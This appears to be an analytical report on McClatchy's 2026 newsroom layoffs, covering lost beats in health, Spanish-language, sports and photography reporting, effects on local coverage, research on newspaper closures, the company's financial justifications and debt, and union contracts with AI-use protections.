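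Fewer of the identified jobs were in health. At the Herald-Leader, Alex Acquisto had reported on health and politics for seven years, most recently as an enterprise reporter, developing longer stories rather than following the day's news. Acquisto told Kentucky Public Radio that the layoffs were a loss to the whole state. This is plausible, since health policy is largely set by state government and affects people well beyond Lexington. The other health reporting job was probably at a bilingual paper in Fresno.

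McClatchy laid off Piper Hansen, who covered business in Lexington, and a State College reporter who covered both business and schools. Colleagues said the State College reporter was often the first in the area to report restaurant openings and school district decisions. With that one layoff, State College lost both accountability reporting and the kind of local news people commonly read, such as restaurant openings.

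### Spanish-language news

McClatchy laid off Spanish-speaking journalists in Miami, Fresno and eastern Washington. In *McClatchy layoffs hurt Spanish-language reporting across the U.S*, Salanga (2026) reports that Latino residents are either the majority or the second-largest group in the areas affected. The 2020 census found that Hispanic residents made up more than two-thirds of Miami-Dade County, more than half of Fresno County and about a third of the two counties around the Tri-City Herald.

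El Nuevo Herald in Miami, whose readers include South Florida's large Cuban and Venezuelan communities, had the largest Spanish-language staff of the three. The Associated Press reported that the paper had lost its entire writing staff. In a Facebook post that Alvarez quotes, Wilfredo Cancio Isla, a former writer for the paper, counted seven people laid off and named four of them: the sportswriter Jorge Ebro, the culture writer Sarah Moreno, the editor Daniel Shoer and the translator Jorge Posada.

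However, McClatchy kept two journalists well known to the same readers: Nora Gámez, who covers Cuba, and Antonio María Delgado, who covers Venezuela. Both accounts could be right if the company counts Gámez and Delgado as Miami Herald staff whose work also appears in Spanish. Either way, "entire writing staff" overstates the loss to McClatchy's Spanish-language readers. They still have specialists on Cuba and Venezuela, but they lost the people who wrote in Spanish about sports and culture, along with an editor and a translator.

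Cancio Isla counts seven people at El Nuevo Herald and 25 at the Miami Herald. Together they make 32, the same as the AP's total, but the AP's total includes four frozen vacancies. Some of the posts Cancio Isla counted may therefore have been empty, or he may have divided up a total that was already circulating.

Ebro announced his departure on 26 September, after 25 years. He was born in Matanzas, Cuba, and his coverage included combat sports, according to Hernandez (2026), in *Sports Journalist Jorge Ebro Departs El Nuevo Herald After 25 Years*. He had followed Cuban fighters for decades in Spanish, and his contacts and background would be difficult to replace, even though English-language sports pages also cover boxing.

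Readers in Miami can get Spanish-language news elsewhere, including from Diario las Américas, which reported the layoffs (Graterol, in *Despidos masivos en McClatchy*). It has sections on Florida, Cuba, Venezuela and the arts, and separate pages for baseball and boxing. These overlap with most of the subjects El Nuevo Herald's writers covered, but they don't show whether Diario las Américas has reporters at county or city meetings. El Nuevo Herald could also draw on translations from the much larger Miami Herald newsroom. With the translator gone, it's unclear who now prepares or checks them.

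The September layoffs included the last reporter at Vida en el Valle, according to the union. McClatchy publishes Vida en el Valle alongside The Fresno Bee, and it is the longest-running bilingual paper in Central California. Its founder, Juan Esparza Loera, told Salanga, "I'm heartbroken."

Vida en el Valle once had six reporters. By July 2024 it was down to Esparza Loera and one other person and was about to stop printing, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. Esparza Loera said he had seen the trouble coming about a decade earlier, when he covered a folk dance performance and people posted photographs of it on social media before he could get back to the office. After Vida en el Valle went online only, Fresno had one Spanish-language newspaper in print, a monthly called Pique.

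A monthly can't do much daily reporting, so the end of staff reporting at Vida en el Valle leaves a larger gap than the loss of one job suggests. In the Center for Health Journalism profile *Maria Ortiz-Briones*, Ortiz-Briones describes covering health issues that affect Latinos in the Central Valley for the paper. Hers may be the job McClatchy cut. Spanish-language broadcasters and websites may cover some of the same subjects, but none of the reports on the layoffs identifies another newsroom in the area with a reporter on Latino health.

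The Tri-City Herald, an English-language paper in southeastern Washington, laid off its only Spanish-speaking reporter. Its remaining reporters cannot directly interview Spanish speakers who know little English, which matters for stories about workplaces, schools, health care or immigration enforcement. A bilingual colleague or interpreter could help with a planned interview, but would be less useful to a reporter calling around on the day of an accident or an arrest. The union and Salanga mention the reporter's language but not their beat, so it is unclear what subjects the reporter covered.

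### Photography, video and sports

The Bradenton Herald laid off a photojournalist who had documented life in Manatee County for 27 years. Staff wrote that the paper no longer has a professional photographer or videographer. Reporters' phone pictures and news agencies' photographs of big events can't fully replace the work of someone who knows the county and has time to wait for a picture.

Larger papers lost only some of their visual staff. The Miami Herald lost its only video producer, its whole audience team and the photographer Alie Skowronski. The union described Skowronski as the paper's only female photographer, which implies that the Herald still has other photographers. Lexington lost two visual journalists, and Charlotte lost the photographer who had worked on the churchyard investigation. State College kept its visuals editor.

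McClatchy also cut sports jobs. The Herald-Leader laid off three sports reporters, including Jared Peck, who covered high school sports. In Miami, in addition to Ebro, the company laid off deputy sports editor Andre Fernandez and sports columnist Michelle Kaufman. The Star-Telegram lost a digital sports reporter whose assignments had included the World Cup and the World Series.

The Tacoma paper lost a sportswriter who had spent decades with McClatchy and had twice been Washington's sports reporter of the year. Staff wrote that this left one person to cover student athletes. In all, McClatchy cut at least eight sports jobs across five papers, counting El Nuevo Herald separately, so the cuts went beyond the kinds of reporting that readers tend to find dry.

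In Lexington and Tacoma, the cuts are likely to be most noticeable in high school sports, which depend much more on the local paper than professional and major college teams do. Those teams will still get plenty of attention from television, specialist sites and national newspapers.

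## Local coverage after the cuts

By early December 2026, there was little direct evidence of how the layoffs had changed local coverage. The clearest change was in Kansas City, where the Star stopped running editorials and opinion columns by its own staff. Most other accounts predict what readers will lose or describe how few journalists are left. Studies of newspaper closures suggest that losing a paper can raise a local government's borrowing costs and weaken competition in its elections, but McClatchy cut staff at its papers rather than closing them.

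### When the laid-off staff left

When the layoffs happened, NewsGuild members predicted that whole subjects and towns would go uncovered. Greg Farmer, the McClatchy executive who explained the cuts to staff, wrote in a memo quoted by Mills Rodrigo that the company remained "deeply committed to local journalism".

Readers could not have tested either prediction right away, because many of those laid off kept working for weeks. The Lexington layoffs took effect two weeks after the announcement. Beck (2026) reported in *The Rabbit Hole*, an article for the newsletter Court Watch, that Tacoma's investigative reporter, Shea Johnson, would leave on 9 October. The ten Idaho Statesman journalists had until 11 October, according to KIVI. Articles from September therefore can't show what these papers published without those staff. By early December, the Boise and Tacoma papers had been without them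 for only about eight weeks.

### Kansas City

Ujiyediin and Love (2026) argued that the cuts affect how local government functions as well as what news people see, in *Layoffs at the Kansas City Star will hurt local communities*, an 18 September podcast episode from the public radio station KCUR. Ujiyediin followed on 29 September with an article, whose headline ended "It may get worse", about communities losing ways to scrutinize public spending.

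Both came out within three weeks of the layoffs, too soon to measure a change in how councils behave. But the reasoning is sound enough. Officials have a reason to be careful with a contract if they expect a reporter to read it, and fewer government reporters will read fewer contracts.

The accountability team the Star lost had questioned leaders in Kansas City and suburbs in Kansas and Missouri, according to a fundraiser quoted by Tony's Kansas City. The team had also investigated the Royals' and Chiefs' stadium negotiations. Other news organizations will follow the stadium talks because of the teams involved. Suburban council meetings are much more likely to go uncovered, although no specific meeting missed by the Star has been reported.

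The Star made a further cut in November. Tony's Kansas City's *Kansas City Star Cancels Opinion Section* (2026) quotes a newsletter in which a former member of the paper's opinion team wrote that the Star was ending editorials and opinion columns by local staff. McClatchy laid off the deputy opinion editor, Derek Donovan, after 31 years at the paper and was moving the rest of the team to different jobs. The blog, which has a long-running feud with the Star, presents this as a switch to AI, but the quoted passage doesn't mention AI.

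Steve Paul, an editor and columnist who retired from the Star in 2016 after more than 40 years, wrote that McClatchy's owners had "given up entirely on local news and comment" (Tony's Kansas City, *Former Kansas City Star Editor Cancels Subscription Over AI 'Slop'*, 2026). That goes too far, since the Star still has reporters and may gain some from the opinion team. Paul also doubted that the editorials still had much of a following, but the former opinion writer says the team broke a lot of news, so readers may lose some reporting along with the commentary.

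### Miami

Lewis complained that the Miami Herald had not reported its own layoffs. This is weak evidence about the rest of the Herald's coverage, because it concerns a single story that was unusually awkward for the paper to write. Lewis also writes for a competitor, Miami Today. But a large local employer had cut dozens of jobs, and the Herald's readers had to learn about it elsewhere.

Readers had several sources of local news, including the University of Miami's student newspaper, which covered the layoffs in Liber's *Future of journalism in question after Miami Herald layoffs* (2026).

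The Herald's city hall coverage would be better evidence, but no one appears to have compared it before and after the paper lost its city hall reporter.

### Boise, Tacoma and North Carolina

Beck points out that the Idaho Statesman's nine remaining journalists must cover a state of 1.8 million people and more than 80,000 square miles. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the paper is unlikely to have covered all of Idaho closely with 22 journalists either. The effect on Boise is a bigger concern. Michael Lycklama, a Statesman sports reporter who chairs the Idaho NewsGuild, told Mills Rodrigo that staff had received "no kind of plan or roadmap". The interview was published on 8 October, three days before the layoffs took effect. Managers may have reassigned beats since then, but no account describes how.

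Johnson had covered the civil courts in Tacoma as well as doing investigations, so the departure left two gaps. Johnson told Beck that the remaining staff would be "stretched even thinner", with less time for in-depth reporting. A court beat is particularly hard for a colleague to take over for a few hours a week. Court Watch's editor, in a note introducing Beck's article, describes what reporters learn by being at the court regularly, such as which evening a clerk tends to upload unsealed records. A reporter who checks the court files only occasionally will still hear about the big cases but may miss those that nobody announces.

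Mecia (2026), in *McClatchy's biggest misstep*, estimated that the layoffs cut The Charlotte Observer's newsroom by about a quarter, to around 25 people. Mecia is a former Observer journalist who now runs a competitor, The Charlotte Ledger, but the estimate is consistent with the eight or so layoffs that others reported. The newsroom had nearly 300 people at its peak about 20 years ago and had lost almost nine-tenths of them before September, so much of the decline that longtime readers notice must date from those years.

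In *Make newspapers great again*, a column for the website NC Spin, Pearce complains that the home page of Raleigh's News & Observer is full of restaurant reviews, grocery-store news and celebrity swimsuit photos. Pearce still finds some reporting on government there, but less than the paper used to offer. Pearce compares the paper with what it was years ago, so the column can't show what changed in September. Pearce says McClatchy cut newsroom jobs in Raleigh too but gives no number, and none of the local counts of the layoffs includes the News & Observer.

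### How other newsrooms have responded

Other local newsrooms reported on the layoffs, but none is known to have hired laid-off staff or added reporters to cover their beats. No new outlet is known to have resulted from the layoffs either. It is still early, since some of the journalists could not start other work until October.

In North Carolina, existing outlets could fill some of the gaps. Pearce lists 13, including The Charlotte Ledger, The Assembly and N.C. Health News. Several cover the whole state or a single subject, so they are more likely to report on health policy than on a dispute at a Charlotte school board meeting. Pearce quotes Mecia, who points to outlets in Baltimore, Memphis and Charleston, South Carolina, that are investing in more journalists in the hope that good work will attract subscribers, advertisers and donors. A rival could try this in a McClatchy city, but it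 would need money to pay reporters until that income arrived.

Tofel expects the opposite at McClatchy itself. Tofel predicts that thinner papers will lose more readers, leading to more cuts, until the papers close or the owner gives them to nonprofits. The cut to the Star's opinion section came within two months of that prediction. It fits the pattern, but there is no way to tell whether lost readers caused it without readership figures from after September.

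### How to count local stories

No one is known to have counted the local stories in any McClatchy paper before and after the layoffs. Such a count would need to account for AI-generated articles, which an AI-detection company estimated made up as much as 12% of The Kansas City Star's articles from June to August, before the cuts. The journalist Dan Margolies gave that figure in a newsletter quoted in Tony's Kansas City's *Here's How Kansas City Star Slowly Transitions Into AI Slop* (2026).

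Suppose a paper published 200 staff-reported local stories and 50 AI-generated articles in a month before the layoffs, then 120 and 150 in a month afterward. Its total output would have risen from 250 to 270, while the number of staff-reported local stories fell by 40%.

A useful count of a paper's local stories would include only those that a journalist reported for the paper about its own area. It would exclude summaries and alternate versions of the same story, and articles from news agencies and other McClatchy papers. The comparison should start in mid-October 2026, after the last known departures, and use the same weeks of 2025 as a baseline, because budgets, schools and sports follow the calendar. Election stories would need a separate count, because 2026 had midterm elections and 2025 did not. Researchers would also have to count stories at similar papers that had no layoffs, to see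 how much of any change was common to the industry.

Even this would count a brief item the same as a long investigation. As a second measure, researchers could list every city council, county commission and school board meeting in both periods and record how many led to a story within a week. Tacoma, Bradenton and State College would be good places to start, because their papers lost reporters who covered those bodies. Anyone with access to the papers' archives and the governments' public calendars could do this without McClatchy's help.

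### Research on newspaper closures

Research on earlier newspaper closures gives some idea of how a loss of local coverage can affect public borrowing costs. *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (Gao, Lee and Murphy, 2020) studied municipal bonds, which cities, counties and other local bodies sell to borrow money. It compared borrowing costs in American counties before and after a newspaper closed there between 1996 and 2015, using nearby counties as controls.

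After a newspaper closed, local governments' borrowing costs rose by 5 to 11 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Gao, Lee and Murphy put the average cost at about $650,000 per bond issue and concluded that a weak local economy did not explain the increase. They also found higher government wages and deficits after closures. They argue that lenders charge more interest because lending is riskier once the newspaper is no longer there to monitor the government.

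If a city borrowed $100 million at a rate 5 to 11 basis points higher, it would pay an extra $50,000 to $110,000 a year in interest while the full amount was outstanding, or $500,000 to $1.1 million over ten years. Only new borrowing would become more expensive, since the interest on a fixed-rate bond doesn't change after the sale. The annual amount is small for such a city, and probably close to the cost of employing one reporter. But one newspaper often covers many borrowers, including counties and school districts, and each could pay more.

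Closures can affect elections too. Schulhofer-Wohl and Garrido (2013), in *Do Newspapers Matter?*, studied the closure of The Cincinnati Post at the end of 2007. In 2008, fewer candidates ran for municipal office in the Kentucky suburbs that had relied most on the Post. Incumbents became more likely to win, and turnout and campaign spending fell. Turnout was still lower in 2010, though the other effects had faded.

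An agreement made 30 years earlier had set the Post's closing date, so a sudden local downturn can't explain the timing. The estimates are imprecise, though, because they are based on one closure and a limited number of elections. The effects appeared even though the rival Cincinnati Enquirer increased its coverage of those suburbs, at least for a time. In McClatchy's cities, too, extra coverage from another newsroom may not quickly make up for the loss.

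### Papers that shrink but stay open

The findings of the closure studies may not apply to McClatchy's papers, all of which still have some staff. Officials in Kansas City and Miami still face newsrooms that can assign several people to a scandal. The studies probably overstate the harm from cuts at papers like these.

Studies of newspaper closures could also understate the harm from cuts. Newspapers usually cut staff for years before they close, so some of the damage may come before the period researchers treat as normal. A closure is also obvious, so it can attract donors or a new competitor. A paper that stays open can keep many of its subscribers while covering less, and readers can't easily tell what it no longer covers.

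Rubado and Jennings (2020) studied staff cuts directly in *Political Consequences of the Endangered Local Watchdog*, matching 11 California newspapers to the cities they covered. Mayoral races were less competitive, on average, in cities whose papers had cut their newsrooms most sharply. The evidence for lower turnout was weaker. This study is the closest match to McClatchy's situation, but it is less convincing about cause than the Cincinnati study, since a city's decline might reduce both newspaper revenue and the number of candidates.

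National figures on the loss of local news largely don't reflect cuts like McClatchy's. *The State of Local News*, an annual report from Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, classifies counties by their number of news outlets. Its 2025 edition found 213 counties with none, which it calls news deserts, and 1,524 with only one. It estimated that about 50 million Americans have limited or no access to local news. The Bradenton Herald counts as one outlet whether it has six journalists or three, and Miami has several other newsrooms, so it is far from being a news desert.

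The closure studies are probably most relevant to Bradenton, where the union says no one left at the Herald will cover local government. The county commission may get no more scrutiny from the Herald than if the paper had closed. The studies are less relevant to Lexington, where the paper lost more people but kept two reporters on city and state government.

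## The reasons the company gave

McClatchy told its staff that it had kept up its spending on local reporters for five years while its revenue from readers fell by 41%. A loss that large would strain any newspaper chain, but the decline doesn't show whether the reporting failed to keep subscribers or stopped even more of them from leaving. The company has also given different impressions of how badly it needed money.

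### Greg Farmer's memo

In the memo explaining the layoffs to staff, Farmer wrote that McClatchy had "made a deliberate choice to maintain our investment in local news reporters", believing this would strengthen the business and its relationship with subscribers. Noveck quotes this passage, and Mecia quotes a fuller version, in which Farmer also wrote that consumer revenue "declined 41% while local news expenses remained largely flat". Patton attributes the 41% figure to an internal analysis, which McClatchy is not known to have published.

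Farmer concluded, "We cannot continue investing where subscriber interest does not support the investment." The company would listen to subscribers and focus on what they value and on work with "the greatest impact", according to the excerpts in Tofel.

Farmer's account of the company's intentions five years ago is believable, because chief executive Tony Hunter described a similar strategy to an industry conference in May 2021. In *The New McClatchy*, Hunter (2021) listed "unique, essential local content" as part of the company's mission and said the company wanted to become a sustainable, digitally driven business.

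The best case for the layoffs is that McClatchy tried this strategy for long enough to judge it. Readers were paying far less, and a company can't keep spending the same amount on reporters indefinitely while its income shrinks. If it has to cut, it makes sense to protect the work that keeps people subscribing.

Older figures from McClatchy give this argument some support. Tim Grieve, then its vice president of news, told Poynter (2017) that the chain ran about 29,000 pieces of local digital content a month, and that 1,000 of them, about 3%, drew more than half the readership. A publisher with these figures might reasonably think it could drop many articles and lose few readers. But it is hard to know beforehand which articles will matter, and a reporter who writes one widely read investigation will also write many short articles that few people open.

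### What the 41% covers

The published excerpts don't give start and end dates for the 41% fall. The figure comes just after Farmer's reference to the past five years, and Tofel also takes it to cover that period, so it probably runs from about mid-2021 to mid-2026. That is an average fall of 10% a year. McClatchy's total revenue, which includes advertising, was falling slightly faster than that before the bankruptcy.

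Consumer revenue normally includes both print and digital subscriptions, and a print subscription usually costs much more. A newspaper can therefore lose revenue when a reader switches from print to digital. McClatchy hasn't said how much of the 41% decline came from print. If most of it did, the decline would reflect the end of the printed paper more than any lack of interest in local reporting.

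The following calculation illustrates the squeeze Farmer described, using a hypothetical paper that took in 100 from readers five years ago and spent 40 on local news. Only the 41% fall and the flat spending come from the memo.

| | Five years ago | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from readers | 100 | 59 |
| Local news costs | 40 | 40 |
| Left for everything else | 60 | 19 |

The 41% fall in revenue reduces the money left after the news budget by more than two-thirds. That money has to cover printing, delivery, technology, sales staff and interest on debt before there is any profit. To bring local news back to 40% of reader revenue, the paper would need to cut its news budget from 40 to about 24.

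The result depends on the assumed news budget. If local news had cost 20 instead of 40, the remainder would have fallen by about half, from 80 to 39. The example also leaves out advertising and the savings on paper and delivery when print subscribers leave. It shows why flat costs become a problem, but not whether any McClatchy paper was losing money.

### Subscribers and visitors

Executives presented a restructuring plan called Project Catalyst to staff at an online meeting on 6 November. They also told staff that McClatchy's publications had lost 17% of their paid digital subscribers and 39% of their unique visitors in the past year, according to Keierleber (2026), in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*. The meeting was off the record, but Keierleber obtained audio of it and a photograph of a slide with the audience figures.

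Neither figure measures revenue. The first counts people who pay for digital access, whether at full price or a small introductory rate. If a paper lost 17% of its digital subscribers and raised the average price by about 20%, its digital subscription revenue would stay the same. The count also excludes people who take only the printed paper, who may account for a large share of what readers pay.

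Unique visitors are the different people who visit a website in a given period, although the software usually counts browsers or devices. Someone who finds one recipe through a search engine counts the same as a subscriber who reads the site every morning. Most casual visitors pay nothing, so when fewer of them come, advertising revenue falls first. Subscriptions can fall later, because fewer people see an offer to subscribe.

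The 17% figure is more worrying, both for Farmer's argument about subscribers and for McClatchy's future, because Hunter's 2021 plan depended on the digital readers who are now leaving. The fall in visitors is harder to interpret. Keierleber notes that people in the industry blame AI for sharply reducing web traffic, and a change in how search engines send readers to news sites would reduce visits even if local interest held steady. McClatchy may also have caused part of the drop by closing its real-time news operation near the start of the year in question, since breaking stories tend to attract casual visitors.

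### Did McClatchy maintain its investment?

Tofel's estimate that flat spending amounts to a cut of a bit over 20% after inflation is slightly too high. If prices rise by that much, the same budget buys about 17% less, which is still a substantial cut. Readers' payments fell much further, by about half after inflation.

McClatchy also cut journalism that may not count as local news. When it closed the Washington bureau and the real-time operation, it "quietly axed dozens of jobs across the organization", according to Status. This doesn't necessarily contradict Farmer, who wrote only about local reporters. But subscribers in Boise or Miami also paid for national politics and breaking news, and may have noticed the reduced coverage. Tofel compares the strategy to selling smaller, less tasty candy bars and expecting sales to rise.

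The bigger weakness is that Farmer's figures lack a comparison. Revenue fell 41%, perhaps because readers didn't value the reporting, but it might have fallen 60% without that reporting. McClatchy had about 30 papers, so it could have checked whether those that kept more of their reporters also kept more of their subscribers. If it did check, it hasn't released the results.

Mecia blames management for chasing clicks instead of building a business that readers would pay for. Mecia cites BuzzFeed, which drew huge audiences with quizzes and viral posts but couldn't turn them into enough revenue. BuzzFeed has cut about 80% of its staff since its peak in 2016. Mecia argues that clicks bring in little advertising revenue and that a local publisher can rarely get enough of them to make money. The Charlotte Observer's website regularly carries articles from Us Weekly, the celebrity magazine whose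 parent company merged with McClatchy. In August McClatchy advertised for two "personality/influencer" positions, one for college sports and one for a Southern lifestyle brand. Each paid up to $106,000, which Mecia says is more than most McClatchy reporters earn.

McClatchy was already trying to increase traffic in 2017, when Grieve described a program to get two widely read stories a day from each newsroom instead of one. At the first two newsrooms to complete it, page views per reporter rose by an average of 26% and 58%. The program increased traffic, which is consistent with Mecia's point that traffic wasn't the same as income. But Mecia, who competes with the Observer, has no subscriber figures to show that a different approach would have worked in Charlotte. Print revenue would probably have fallen under any strategy.

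Other news organizations also cut jobs in the summer of 2026, so the pressure was not unique to McClatchy. USA Today Co., formerly Gannett, made layoffs in early September but wouldn't tell Noveck how many. Its spokesperson referred to changes in audience behavior, markets and technology, and an internal memo described its challenges as "not temporary". At the Associated Press, the union said that 19 US video production jobs had moved to India and that 10 photo editors would lose their jobs during the year. AP had laid off 20 US journalists less than four months earlier, as it moved away from print toward visual journalism to meet the needs of its top customers. AP sells mainly to other organizations, so its cuts are weak evidence about local subscribers. USA Today Co. is a closer comparison, but its explanation was much vaguer than Farmer's, which included a measure and a number.

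### Whether McClatchy needed the cash

After the layoffs, the Idaho NewsGuild formally asked McClatchy for information. The company replied that an inability to pay wages was not the reason for the layoffs, according to Mills Rodrigo, who obtained the request. On 6 November its chief operating officer, Jeff Dorsey, told staff that one purpose of the restructuring was to "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat".

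The two statements could both be true, though they sound contradictory. The reply was about September's layoffs, and Dorsey was talking about a later plan for the whole company. A business can have enough money for this month's wages and still expect to run short in a year or two. McClatchy also had a legal reason to word its answer carefully. Under American labor law, an employer that tells a union during bargaining that it can't afford to pay may have to show the union its financial records.

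Farmer gave a 41% fall in reader revenue as the main reason for the layoffs, so Mills Rodrigo overstates the case in writing that McClatchy has not cited financial headwinds to justify them. Keierleber reports that an unnamed person close to the decision told The New York Times that the layoffs were about "business performance in some areas", not AI. Most likely, McClatchy could pay its journalists in September but no longer wanted to, partly because it expected money to get tighter.

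A proposed tax credit for keeping newsroom jobs could have slightly reduced what McClatchy saved by cutting them in California. Tofel reports that the company cut at least 18 newsroom jobs there, including the entire sports staff in Sacramento, while the credit awaited the governor's signature. The credit would have been worth roughly $325,000 a year for those jobs, or about $18,000 each. It is not surprising that the company didn't wait for it, since that would have covered only part of each salary.

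### Debt and the owner

Keierleber says McClatchy has heavy debt obligations but gives no amount. The latest known figures come from ION Analytics' *McClatchy, RR Donnelley pull off deals to owner Chatham Asset's benefit*, which appears to date from mid-2023. McClatchy had borrowed $210 million through notes due in 2027, then added another $40 million. It could pay the interest on the notes at 11% in cash or at 12.5% "in kind", by adding it to the debt.

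Cash interest on the full $250 million would be $27.5 million a year. Paying 90 people $106,000 each would cost about $9.5 million a year, and most McClatchy reporters earn less than $106,000. Even with benefits included, the interest would be well over twice what the company was likely to save by laying off the 90-odd union members.

Much of the borrowed money went to Chatham. About $115 million from the first offering funded a dividend to the firm, and $30 million from the second funded a further distribution. Only $8 million from the second went into McClatchy's cash balance. The two payments total about $145 million, which is nearly half of Chatham's $312 million bid for the company in 2020 and almost three times the cash part of that bid.

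Both payments fall within the five years that Farmer described, if the article dates from 2023. Farmer's comparison of reader revenue with news spending therefore omits a large cost unrelated to readers or reporters. Farmer's figures could still be right, since revenue could have fallen by 41% with or without the debt, but the debt would have left McClatchy with less money to absorb the fall.

It isn't known how much of this debt remains. McClatchy may have repaid or refinanced it, perhaps when it merged with accelerate360, a media and distribution company. Chatham owns a majority of the merged group, which delivers to more than 56,000 retail locations, according to Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that advised McClatchy on the deal. Dorsey may have meant this whole group, not only the newspapers, when talking about keeping the business afloat. But if the notes are still outstanding,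 McClatchy has to repay or refinance them in 2027, which would be a strong reason to raise cash now.

Chatham had taken control of other publishers by turning loans into ownership. The Miami Herald reported at the time of the McClatchy sale that in 2016 Chatham had exchanged $268 million of debt for 65% of Postmedia, Canada's largest media chain. In 2014, Chatham and another investor had taken over the parent company of the National Enquirer in a similar way. After Chatham's takeover, Postmedia cut almost 40% of its workforce in about four years. McClatchy cut roughly as much over the same period under its previous owners, so a declining newspaper company can make deep cuts without being owned by a hedge fund.

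In a column for Editor and Publisher, Brier Dudley suggests that the layoffs may mean McClatchy's owner, Chatham, is preparing to sell or dismantle the company. The sale of McClatchy's two Georgia papers in July is consistent with that, and cutting costs can make a company easier to sell. But an owner that planned to keep its papers might make the same cuts, and neither McClatchy nor Chatham is known to have announced a wider sale.

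### Accountability reporting and what subscribers read

Critics of the layoffs object to using subscriber interest to decide which reporters to keep. Ariane Lange, the Sacramento Bee investigative reporter, told Mills Rodrigo that if management thinks Miami doesn't need a city hall reporter, it is hard to see this as anything but "pivoting away from journalism". NewsGuild president Jon Schleuss expects that the loss of so many accountability reporters will devastate some communities.

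An article's readership can be a poor guide to its value. A story about a wasteful city contract might have only a few hundred readers, but if the council cancels the contract as a result, every taxpayer benefits. If a newspaper's scrutiny makes officials more careful or leads lenders to charge the city less, residents benefit whether or not they subscribe.

Readership figures may also understate what this reporting is worth to the newspaper. Some people subscribe because they want someone to watch city hall, even though they rarely read about zoning. They might not cancel as soon as the reporter leaves, but they would have less reason to renew. To measure this, McClatchy would need to know why people subscribe and cancel, as well as what they click on. It has not explained how it measured subscriber interest.

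McClatchy would probably reply that benefits to non-subscribers don't pay reporters' salaries. Farmer wrote that the company could not keep investing without enough interest from subscribers, and a business losing revenue can't ignore that. Farmer still promised serious work that was "differentiated, consequential and difficult to replicate" and relied on sources, investigation and verification.

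That description fits many of the people McClatchy laid off, including city hall reporters and the Charlotte Observer's investigative team. The cuts also do not follow an obvious pattern of reader demand. They affected coverage of so many subjects that Tofel could not tell what the company thinks subscribers value most. The sports cuts are especially hard to explain, since sports is usually among the more popular parts of a newspaper.

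McClatchy may have had good reasons for individual cuts, such as low readership for a reporter's work or a paper's poor finances. But the figures it has released cover the chain as a whole. They support the claim that its revenue from readers fell, but not the claim that subscribers had little interest in the reporting it cut.

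## What union contracts protected

Union contracts gave at least some of the laid-off journalists severance pay, and probably several weeks' notice, but there is no sign that any contract prevented a layoff. In Washington and Idaho, McClatchy had agreed less than three months before the layoffs not to use AI to replace staff. That promise may limit the company's use of AI to do the laid-off journalists' work there, but as of early December there were no reports of a union testing it.

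### The May walkout

On 26 May 2026, journalists at the Idaho Statesman and McClatchy's four Washington papers went on strike for a day. In *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations*, West (2026) reported that they wanted better pay, limits on AI and time for difficult stories. The Washington contract had expired almost a year earlier, and most journalists had gone at least two years without a raise. About a third of the union's members in the state earned less than $50,000.

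Weeks before the strike, the guilds filed charges accusing McClatchy of bargaining in bad faith. They said the company hadn't sent people with real authority to the talks or answered a request for information. The guilds called the walkout a strike over unfair labor practices. If the charges hold up, McClatchy can't permanently replace the strikers, which American law would allow if they had struck only over pay. None of the reports covers the outcome of the charges.

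Kristine Sherred, the Washington guild's chair, told West that McClatchy's negotiators were saying they "couldn't possibly pay more" while the company spent money on AI. McClatchy later told the Idaho guild that an inability to pay wages was not behind the layoffs. Sherred was paraphrasing, and the negotiators may have meant only that the company was unwilling to pay more. If they used the words she gave, the two statements are hard to reconcile.

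### The contracts of June and August

The guilds announced on Monday 29 June that their members had ratified three-year contracts, according to Boise State Public Radio's *After yearlong union bargaining, Idaho Statesman news team reaches deal* (2026). Columbia Journalism Review dates this to July, but the local reports are closer to the event. The contracts covered 52 members at the five papers, according to KNKX's *Pacific Northwest newspapers secure contract with McClatchy* (2026).

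Members won raises of 7.2% to 15.5% over three years. McClatchy had previously offered a 2% raise for one year and a 3% signing bonus. The company kept to its offer on the minimum salary for existing staff, which rose from $48,000 to $52,000. The union's last reported proposal was $1,000 higher.

The AI terms were new. Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026) gives the fullest list:

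- McClatchy may not use AI to replace staff or to reduce their pay or hours.
- AI may not do union members' work without their direct control.
- A human must review anything AI generates before publication.
- The company must tell readers when it uses AI, and may not use it to impersonate journalists.
- Managers may not discipline a member for a chatbot's mistakes or force anyone to rely on AI as a source of fact.

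Some of these protections took months to win. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) reported that in January, McClatchy crossed out a draft sentence requiring human direction and review of any AI-created content. The company wanted the rule to cover only content that AI had "substantially" created. The published summaries of the final contracts don't include that qualifier, which suggests that the union won on this point.

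The summaries' disagreement over union members' role in AI use could matter more. Salish Current describes "direct control" by union members, but The Stand's *Workers at five PNW newspapers ratify contract* (2026) describes "direct oversight". If a journalist has to control the tool, the company needs someone working on each AI article, whereas oversight might only require one person to approve a large number of them.

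McClatchy's unions can't bargain as a single group, so these terms don't apply elsewhere in the chain. Even the Idaho and Washington guilds, which belong to the same regional union, bargained for separate contracts, according to NABET-CWA's *Newspaper Guild Members Hold One-Day ULP Strike*.

At the Centre Daily Times in State College, Pennsylvania, staff organized in May after McClatchy introduced its AI tool, and ratified their first contract in August. It covers eight workers, raises pay by at least 7% over three years and lets journalists withhold their bylines from AI-assisted stories. The company must also give 30 days' notice of a major change in technology. The highlights in The NewsGuild-CWA's *Centre Daily Times journalists of Central Pennsylvania win first contract* don't mention layoffs or severance. The full contract may cover both, but McClatchy still laid off three of the paper's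 five news reporters a few weeks later.

### Layoff terms

The Modesto Bee's contract for 2024 to 2026 shows in detail how a McClatchy agreement can handle layoffs. No report says that the paper lost anyone in September, and the copy of the Pacific Media Workers Guild's *Agreement* (2024) posted by the union has a blank date, so the signed version may differ slightly. These are its main terms:

| Subject | Modesto Bee contract |
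|---|---|
| Notice | Four weeks in writing, or at least two weeks plus pay for the remainder |
| Severance, full-time staff | Two weeks' pay per year of service, with a minimum of 4 weeks and a maximum of 26 |
| Severance, part-time staff | One week's pay per year of full-time equivalent service, with a minimum of 2 weeks and a maximum of 4 |
| Recall | One year on a rehire list, for those who ask within seven days |
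| Health insurance | Continues to the end of the month of the layoff |
| New technology | 30 days' notice to the union if it requires substantial retraining or reduces job opportunities |

The company alone decides when to lay people off and how many, and the union can't take those decisions to an arbitrator. The union has more grounds to challenge the choice of a particular person, because managers must consider skills, past performance, seniority and other qualifications. But seniority is decisive only when the other factors are equal.

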